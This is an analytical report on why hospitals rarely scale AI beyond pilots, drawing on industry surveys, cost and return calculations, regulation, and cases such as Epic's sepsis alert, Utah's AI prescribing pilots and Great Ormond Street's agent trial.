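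A better AI model would have solved only a small part of this. Current models can read PDF files easily, but no model can report who is on duty without access to the roster. The problem couldn't have appeared during the pilot, because the new roster app came three years later.

This is one tool in one hospital, and there are few similar accounts to compare it with. *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System*, a review of studies up to April 2022, included only successful projects, partly because published accounts of failures were scarce. Hospitals have little reason to publicise a tool they dropped, so it is hard to say which of the six steps causes the most failures.

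### What executives say is holding them back

Several surveys from 2026 asked healthcare organisations about scaling AI. *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026) covers one by Google Cloud. *Healthcare AI pilots outpace sector's regulatory readiness* (SecurityBrief UK, 2026) covers one by Kyndryl, which manages computer systems for large organisations. Qventus, a supplier of hospital AI, reports another in *The AI pilot to payoff gap is widening* (2026). The table lists them with KPMG's technology report and the KLAS study.

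| Sponsor | Respondents | Findings | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 128 technology leaders | Cybersecurity, unreliable data and regulation are the biggest barriers to AI | Advice |
| Google Cloud | Healthcare executives | Nearly 60% had problems with integration and deployment | Cloud computing and AI |
| Kyndryl | Healthcare organisations | 76% have more pilots than they can scale | IT services and compliance tools |
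| KLAS and the Center for Connected Medicine | 27 health systems | 63% have an AI strategy that is still developing or ad hoc, and 4% have an advanced one | Research on health software (KLAS) |
| Qventus | More than 60 technology leaders | 4% have scaled AI with measurable outcomes | AI for hospitals |

Kyndryl had a commercial interest in its survey, which it publicised alongside a new product that turns regulations into rules for AI software. SecurityBrief UK doesn't give the sample size. The 76% is also less alarming than it sounds, because pilots are supposed to weed out tools that don't work. A hospital that could scale every pilot would be running very few or testing only tools it already expected to work.

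The Qventus figure of 4% is useful because the question was worded much like KPMG's top answer, which 2% of chief executives chose. The Qventus respondents were technology leaders. In KPMG's own survey, 13% of technology leaders reported AI "at scale", but when the question also required measurable outcomes, as Qventus's did, the share was close to the chief executives' 2%. This supports the view that the question's wording matters more than who answers it, although 4% of the Qventus sample is only two or three people.

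In its technology report, KPMG (2026) describes weak governance and limited expertise as the most significant challenge, cited by 42% of leaders. That appears to be the share who ranked it among their top five barriers to collaborating on emerging technology, a wider subject than scaling AI. No single barrier dominates, since each of the twelve listed made the top five for between 29% and 42% of leaders.

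KPMG's consultants mostly blame old systems and a lack of coordination. Jonathan Di Michiel of KPMG Australia describes many small trials that "produce amazing results" but are hard to extend across a whole health system because the underlying systems don't connect. The ChatAI case supports his point about connections, but it also shows that replacing old systems, the usual remedy, doesn't always help. ChatAI worked with the old roster software and lost its data when the hospital modernised.

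### What AI costs and who gains

The hospital that ran ChatAI paid for licences, monthly hosting on a secure government cloud and staff to support users. People in each department also spent time uploading data. In a pilot, most of these costs can go unnoticed because the project team does the work without billing for it.

Software suppliers mainly charge per user or by usage. With a per-user licence, each use costs more when the tool is used less. At a hypothetical price of US$200 a month, a doctor with 200 visits a month who uses a scribe in every visit gets notes for $1 each. If the doctor uses it in only one visit out of five, each note costs $5. Clinicians used a scribe in about one visit out of five at the health system that offered one to more than 2,400 of them.

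With usage-based pricing, the hospital pays for the amount of text the AI processes, measured in tokens (fragments of words). Low use costs little, but the bill grows with every new ward and is harder to predict. Deloitte warns that a tool can speed up work and still lose money if usage costs rise faster than the benefits. According to Hughes, unpredictable costs were also one of the two main difficulties in the Google Cloud report.

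*Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, the plan to evaluate AI in 12 NHS imaging networks in England, describes the existing evidence on real-world use and cost-effectiveness as limited.

Whoever pays for a tool may not be the one who gains from it. If the pressure ulcer alert works, patients avoid a painful wound and some go home sooner. A hospital paid a fixed sum per admission keeps the savings from a shorter stay, but one paid per day loses income and the insurer gains. The same can happen inside a hospital, when the nursing department pays for the alert and another department gets the savings.

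Hospitals often buy AI to help their staff rather than to improve their finances. In *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a survey of 43 American health systems, 72% ranked reducing the burden on staff and improving their satisfaction among their top two goals for AI, and few chose financial goals. An AI scribe that lets doctors finish on time meets that goal, but it doesn't generate money to pay for next year's licence.

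Wilman (2026), in *Oplopende IT-kosten bedreigen digitalisering ziekenhuizen*, reports KPMG's finding that Dutch hospitals have to keep investing more in new technology and security while their permanent funding lags behind. To keep using a tool that started on project money, a hospital has to pay for it from that tight budget.

### Why savings are hard to trace to a tool

During a pilot, the wards without the tool provide a comparison. Once every ward has the tool, the hospital can only compare results from before and after the rollout. If patients go home half a day sooner in the year after a hospital introduces a discharge-planning tool, the reason could be the tool, a milder flu season or a new nursing home nearby.

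A staggered rollout avoids much of this problem. The Wisconsin scribe trial had a comparison group for most of its length because clinicians started at different times. A hospital that already plans to introduce a tool in stages could draw lots for the order at little extra cost.

The answer chosen by 2% of organisations requires both full rollout and measurable benefits, which therefore partly work against each other. Deloitte's *Healthcare CFOs Face a Wide Readiness Gap* (2026) appears to offer direct evidence of this. Deloitte surveyed 64 American finance chiefs in spring 2026, half from large health systems and half from health insurers. Among the 44% of organisations with broader use of generative AI, only 18% consistently measured AI's effect on revenue or costs, compared with 31% of those at an earlier stage.

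But these percentages represent roughly 5 of 28 organisations and 11 of 36, a difference of little more than one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The survey is better evidence that few organisations in either group measured the financial effect well. Qventus similarly found that 80% of technology leaders struggled to quantify the return on AI.

Most technology leaders (69%) found traditional performance indicators insufficient for AI. KPMG suggests this is because AI's effects can appear in different places and at different times. Yet 45% of the same leaders said AI and related technologies produced 31% to 40% of the value they got from technology. It is hard to see how so many could give such a precise estimate if most lacked adequate measures.

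Deloitte also analysed 17,622 press releases and newsroom articles from 62 health systems and insurers. Among those about technology, the share describing demonstrated value rose from 9% in 2023 to 19% in 2026, while roughly 35% to 45% described value that was still expected. Becker's *Healthcare's widening AI ROI gap* adds that the demonstrated value was more often operational or clinical than financial. Organisations with large, provable savings would have good reason to announce them, so the rarity of such announcements suggests that few have large savings or can prove them.

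### Whether a return within a year is realistic

KPMG's technology report gives figures on returns for digital technology as a whole, not only AI. Of the healthcare technology leaders, 57% reported a return of 91% to 100%, and 30% said their returns exceeded their investment. The report's summary describes the 57% as "at breakeven", but its main text describes them as "less than breakeven", as does KPMG's press release, *Healthcare at a pivotal moment* (2026).

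The safest reading of KPMG's figures is that most healthcare organisations roughly recover what they spend on digital technology and a minority clearly gain. An organisation that spends $50 million and gets back 91% has lost $4.5 million, while one that gets back 100% has broken even, yet both fall in the same band. KPMG also states that most organisations break even after about 12 months. That can't be true if 57% are below breakeven, but it could be if many of them are at or very near 100%.

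Among the chief executives in KPMG's autumn survey, 23% expected a return on their AI investment within six to twelve months. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 32%. ICT&health doesn't explain when the six to twelve months begin, so the 23% could include both a hospital that began investing three years ago and expects its first gains next summer and one that plans to buy a tool tomorrow and recover its money by then.

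A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on small differences. In this example, a hospital buys scribes for 100 doctors at $2,400 per doctor per year and spends $100,000 on connection, testing and training. Each extra visit brings in $150 after other costs, and doctors work 46 weeks a year. These figures are invented, but the numbers of extra visits come from the estimate and confidence limits in the study of five American health systems.

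| Extra visits per doctor per week | Extra income per year | Licences per year | Time to recover the $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (lower limit) | $117,300 | $240,000 | Never |
| 0.49 (estimate) | $338,100 | $240,000 | About 12 months |
| 0.81 (upper limit) | $558,900 | $240,000 | About 4 months |

The same product could pay for itself by spring or never, and a hospital can't tell which from the best available study. A hospital with a fixed annual budget would get no extra income from the visits, so it would have to recover its costs through savings elsewhere.

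A return within a year is plausible for one well-chosen tool, particularly in billing, where the gain is directly financial, but optimistic for AI across a whole organisation. The hospital-wide ChatAI project took about eight months just to reach launch. In KPMG's first-quarter AI Pulse survey, only 6% of healthcare executives reported an established return, while about four times that share of chief executives now expect one within a year.

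Finance chiefs seem more patient. In Deloitte's survey, 85% of those with broader use of AI and 72% of those at an earlier stage expected their AI investments to break even in less than five years, though some of them may expect this within one year.

### How regulation affects scaling

Some regulatory work is done once per tool, and some grows as the tool spreads. A supplier that has approval to sell an alert as a medical device doesn't need new approval for each ward that uses it for the same purpose. Such rules can keep a tool out of a hospital altogether, but they also make it more sensible to use one approved tool widely than to try ten in one ward each. With ChatAI, the work grew with use, because the hospital had to seek approval for every upload from every department.

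In the European Union, medical device and data protection laws already apply to AI in hospitals. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety check, as many medical devices do.

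The high-risk duties were therefore not in force when KPMG surveyed its chief executives, and can't have directly stopped anyone from scaling AI. They may still have discouraged some purchases, since a hospital that signs a five-year contract in 2026 needs a tool that will comply in 2028. The postponement gives suppliers more time to prepare, but hospitals that want to see which products will meet the rules must wait longer.

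The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI that counts as a medical device, federal privacy law protects patients' records, and some states have added their own rules, which complicates compliance for hospital groups that operate in several states. Scribes and billing software generally don't need the FDA's approval, but doctors at the American health systems with detailed records still used scribes in only a minority of visits. AI regulation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason tools fail to spread there.

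In Kyndryl's survey, 31% of respondents named regulation and compliance as a key barrier to moving beyond pilots, and only 30% felt prepared to keep up with changing rules. KPMG's Beccy Fenton says in the technology report that some companies with healthcare AI have turned away from the UK and the EU because of their high regulatory bar. If she is right, regulation affects which tools hospitals can buy more than how widely they use the ones they have.

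### Zuyderland's move to a common programme

Zuyderland Medical Center, in the south of the Netherlands, is KPMG's main example of a hospital that has moved beyond scattered pilots. It has about 980 beds and more than 4,500 employees. Its AI projects used to be small and spread across departments, according to KPMG (2025), which advised the hospital on its AI strategy.

Zuyderland began by teaching staff about AI and asking them for ideas. They came up with more than fifty. From these the hospital chose four priorities:

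- reducing administrative work
- matching the supply of care to demand
- new forms of care, such as diagnosis with AI support
- more personalised care

It also set rules for when to buy a tool, build one or develop one with a partner, and gave a central team the job of working with clinicians to introduce AI.

The university hospital in Groningen introduced its first AI application in 2023. It delivered much less than expected because the hospital hadn't asked staff what they needed, a representative says in ICT&health's *Van AI-pilot naar echte zorgimpact*. The hospital now has a desk where any employee can propose a use for AI.

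Zuyderland also replaced much of its underlying technology after a two-day IT failure in 2020 led to cancelled appointments and operations. KPMG's *Innovating healthcare* describes how the hospital moved its electronic health record to Microsoft's cloud with help from KPMG and Microsoft, and is building a shared data platform there. An AI centre followed in April 2026. One of its projects is a "digital nurse" that answers patients' routine questions at the bedside.

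Staffing is the clearest sign of a lasting commitment. Zuyderland planned to have 40 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI in 2026, or roughly one for every 110 employees, according to ICT&health's *Hoe Zuyderland 11.000 patiënten thuis begeleidt*. The same article says the hospital made its programme for digital care at home part of normal operations straight away, without a pilot, and that the board backed it from the start.

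Evidence of results is much weaker. Conclusion's *Zuyderland Medical Centre makes care more predictable* (2025) describes software that forecasts the number of emergency department patients with around 90% accuracy. The hospital uses the forecasts to plan staff and beds. Conclusion, which helped build the forecasting software, credits it and the data platform with saving time and money but gives no amounts.

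The 90% accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a simpler method to compare it with. If an emergency department averages 100 arrivals a day and they vary only by chance, guessing 100 every day will be off by about 8% on average, or 92% accurate. Real arrivals also vary with the season and the day of the week, so the software may well do better than a fixed guess. A fair test would compare the software with a simple average for the same weekday and month, then check whether better forecasts led to fewer temporary staff or shorter waits.

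Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of Zuyderland's AI programme. KPMG and Conclusion both worked for the hospital and use it to advertise their services. KPMG's account lists scaling AI across clinical and operational workflows among the things Zuyderland will explore next, so by that description the hospital would not yet belong among the 2%.

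## Whether a low share is a failure or sensible caution

Some AI tools have good evidence behind them, and patients lose out when hospitals are slow to adopt them. Others have worked much less well in hospitals than their developers reported. The 2% figure doesn't show whether hospitals are neglecting good tools or turning down bad ones, because either can keep a hospital from giving KPMG's top answer.

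### The case for going faster

The argument for speed has three steps:

1. Some AI tools have proven benefits.
2. Demand for care is growing faster than the supply of staff.
3. Each year of delay therefore costs patients care they could have had.

In its healthcare technology report, KPMG urges leaders "to lead, not follow". It argues that ageing populations are driving up demand while funding may not keep pace and staff are scarce. Beccy Fenton warns that steady, incremental improvement "risks leaving healthcare behind", and calls for "controlled acceleration". But KPMG also tells hospitals to test tools rigorously before launch and to keep people involved in checking them.

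A Dutch blog post, ICT&health's *Realisatie van AI in de zorg is niet ambitieus genoeg*, criticises the national AI programme as unambitious. The health ministry published a nine-page draft summary of the programme on 30 September 2026. According to the post, the programme arranges to introduce a single tool, an AI scribe. The post agrees that paperwork should come first, but compares the scribe to one piece of a jigsaw puzzle with no picture on the box.

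The government's target supports this criticism. Dutch care providers spend 30% to 40% of their time on administration, according to the draft, and the government wants to reduce this to 20% by 2030, a cut of 10 to 20 percentage points. In the study of five American health systems, scribes saved about 3% of clinicians' scheduled hours. If the Dutch scribe did about as well, it would achieve about 15% to 30% of the cut.

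Some AI tools do have proven benefits. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support found 67 more of every 1,000 cancers at screening. If a country has 1,000 such cancers a year and delays a comparable system for two years, about 134 women will learn of their cancer later. The trial doesn't show how many of them would die as a result.

Waiting for treatment can also be deadly. In a 2020 *BMJ* review of 34 studies, Timothy Hanna and colleagues found that each four-week delay in cancer surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. A delay in buying AI can raise that risk only if the AI would have shortened the wait, and AI scribes in outpatient clinics add about half a visit per clinician per week. The argument for speed is therefore strong for AI-supported mammography and much weaker for AI in general, which is what KPMG wants hospitals to invest in.

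### The case for caution

The opposing argument rests on four claims:

1. A tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.
2. A faulty tool does more harm the more widely hospitals use it.
3. Hospitals are often poor at noticing that a tool has gone wrong.
4. A hospital that waits can learn from other hospitals' mistakes without risking its own patients.

A fault in software that 500 hospitals use can endanger patients in all of them on the same day, whereas a doctor who misremembers a dose endangers only their own patients. The supplier can also correct the fault everywhere at once, so the risk is more a reason to monitor AI well than to avoid using it widely. But good monitoring is rare, and most healthcare technology leaders told KPMG that traditional performance indicators were not enough to track AI.

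Many of these leaders are cautious by their own account. In KPMG's report, 55% called their organisation a fast follower, meaning it adopts technology quickly once others have proved it. Only 35% called it an early adopter, one of the lowest shares in any sector. On a related question, 44% preferred to wait for proven technology, 33% adopted selectively and 23% were willing to adopt disruptive technology at scale. These answers concern technology as a whole, not just AI.

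In the same group, 55% called their organisation a fast follower and 76% expected to deploy AI at scale within a year. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% gave both answers (55 + 76 − 100). These respondents may have thought that others had already proved the technology.

Hospitals that wait for others to try AI first depend on those early adopters to publish their failures as well as their successes. Hospitals have little reason to publicise a tool they dropped, so one that waits for years could still be unable to tell effective products from well-marketed ones.

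Jaz Dhaliwal, a KPMG partner who trained as a doctor, argues that organisations with a disciplined "fail fast" culture usually get value from technology sooner than those that wait and see. This is reasonable advice for invoice software, but a tool that influences treatment may harm a patient even if it fails quickly.

Patient-safety specialists have raised similar concerns. ECRI, an American non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, put AI at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2025, and the misuse of AI chatbots at the top for 2026.

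Clinicians have also objected to particular projects. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to immediately suspend a pilot in which AI from a company called Doctronic renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions. The board feared that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. But the state planned to let the AI renew prescriptions without prior approval if the early results were good.

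### A sepsis alert that missed two cases in three

Epic once offered a sepsis alert with its health records software, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Epic reported that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 76% to 83% chance of getting a higher risk score from the alert than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the alert on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. By the same measure, its accuracy was 63%. It went off in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

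Epic released an overhauled version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the Michigan figures don't describe the newer product. They do support the claim that a tool can perform much worse in a new hospital than its supplier's tests suggest. But the case also counts against simply waiting, because the Michigan researchers found the fault by checking software that their hospital was using. If every hospital had waited for another to do this, nobody would have found it.

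Another sepsis alert, developed at Johns Hopkins University and used in five hospitals, did much better. Roy Adams and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 that, among flagged patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for differences between patients. The study wasn't randomised, and clinicians may respond faster on wards that also give better care in other ways. Still, a hospital that rejected all sepsis alerts because of Epic's early version might have missed a useful one.

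### Skill loss and over-trust

A tool can work as intended and still make clinicians worse at working without it. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. The AI points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of them before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

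The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The study compared 1,443 procedures before and after a change, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. The study also does not show that patients are worse off while the AI is running, and randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with such tools.

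The loss of skill matters when the AI is unavailable. A complete rollout would leave fewer colonoscopies without AI, but it would make an outage more harmful because more doctors would be out of practice. Hospitals have outages, such as Zuyderland's two-day IT failure in 2020. A hospital could reduce the risk by having doctors perform some procedures without AI and tracking how many adenomas they find.

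Trusting AI too much causes harm while it is in use. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

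Radiologists in an experiment know that no patient depends on their answer, so they may be more careful in real work. But the result weakens the common reassurance that a clinician checks everything medical AI produces, because a clinician who tends to agree with the software catches fewer of its mistakes.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults with mild or moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physicians check less as the pilot goes on:

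| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every prescription, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions, after the AI has issued them |

Accounts of the review stages differ. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which follows the company's blog post, describes two physicians in the first stage, reviews at least weekly in the second and a 10% sample each month in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician, then daily reviews, then weekly samples.

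To move to the next stage, the company needs enough patients to sign up. According to ABC News, it also needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no serious adverse events. The first stage has to last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

These conditions are better than none, but not very demanding. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations before the pilot, so the AI could do slightly worse and still pass. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation before deciding for themselves may also agree too readily, as the radiologists did.

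The patient numbers are too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the first 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would reach 3.6%. With 500 patients and no events, it would reach 0.7%. The third stage uses a 10% sample, so a mistake that affected one patient in 1,000 would turn up in the sample only about once in every 10,000 prescriptions. Physicians will also review every case with a side effect, which should catch a cream that burns the skin but might miss a wrong diagnosis.

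Accepting this uncertainty is sensible for acne because the treatments are familiar and serious harm is unlikely. The same conditions would be too weak for heart medicines. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, justifies such experiments by citing a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices.

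Nolla sends Utah monthly reports, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's output causes. But the agreement can relax only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the software is a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration review.

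A staged pilot also doesn't stop a state from widening what it allows. When Utah defended the Doctronic pilot in April, it listed as a safeguard that the AI could not start new prescriptions. Less than six months later, it let Nolla's AI do so. Each decision may be reasonable, given how mild acne creams are, but the medical board had grounds to worry about where the programme was heading. Boyd told KSL that board members helped develop the acne pilot. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to extend it to patients as young as 13.

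### AI agents at Great Ormond Street Hospital

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, has chosen a slower start. In November 2026, it announced a 15-month programme to test AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks in other software rather than only producing text. NHS England is helping to fund it, and the hospital's partners are Amazon Web Services and the software company Hyland, according to Hyland's *Great Ormond Street Hospital announces first-of-its-kind agentic AI programme* (2026).

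An NHS hospital will first use AI agents for two administrative tasks rather than clinical ones. One task, described in ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026), is matching suppliers' statements with invoices and finding discrepancies. Staff will keep doing the work manually alongside the agents while the hospital compares the results.

Under this arrangement, an agent's mistakes need not harm the hospital, because staff don't act on its output. But someone has to examine the cases where the agent and staff disagree, such as when the agent flags an invoice that staff passed, because either could be right. A hospital that assumed staff were right would count errors that the agent caught and staff missed as false alarms.

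Running the agents in parallel also saves no time, since people still do all the work, and it doesn't test whether staff will trust the agents too much once they rely on them. To find out, the hospital would need a further stage in which the agents are in real use and closely checked. Its chief clinical information officer, Shankar Sridharan, seems aware of this gap. He told ICT&health that "the challenge is not simply making the technology work" but operating it safely, reliably and at scale.

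The hospital does intend to scale AI. HTN, a British health technology news site, reports that the hospital's AI strategy sets aside years one to three for scaling AI use and developing a system to monitor it, with "full integration" from the third year. Under that plan, the hospital would choose one of the lower answers in KPMG's survey for several years. A low answer from a hospital on such a schedule would not indicate failure.

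### Judging each use by its own evidence

The two sepsis alerts suggest that hospitals should judge each AI tool separately, whereas the arguments for speed and for caution both treat AI as one thing to adopt faster or slower. On this view, the share of organisations with AI everywhere is the wrong target. A hospital would adopt each tool when the evidence for that use was good enough, and require more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. It might introduce AI-supported mammography this year, test a sepsis alert on its own patients before using it, and turn down a chatbot altogether.

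A hospital that adopts AI cautiously might never be among the 2% that have scaled it, but its patients could be better off than those of a hospital that has put AI into every workflow.

The main objection comes from Fenton's argument about redesigning care. Hospitals that pick tools one at a time may end up with good tools and the same queues, because testing an AI scribe in a clinic, for example, won't show that the operating theatre is full.

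Shared costs add to the problem. Suppose six tools would each bring a hospital $50,000 a year in benefits after their own running costs, but all six depend on a data platform and a monitoring team that together cost $200,000 a year. Each tool would look like a waste of money if assessed alone, even though all six together would bring in $300,000 a year and leave the hospital $100,000 better off.

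Both points are good reasons to evaluate some tools as a group, but not to put AI everywhere. A hospital could test a redesigned hip pathway as a single change, including the scribe, the scheduling software and the extra theatre slots, and measure the time from referral to operation. If the wait didn't get shorter, the hospital would have no more reason to spread the redesign than a tool that had failed.

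Health systems could also measure delay more directly than KPMG's survey does by publishing, for each AI use with strong evidence, the share of eligible patients whose care uses it. For example, they could report the share of screening mammograms that radiologists read with AI support. Because the evidence for these uses is strong, a low share would be much harder to defend as caution than KPMG's 2%.
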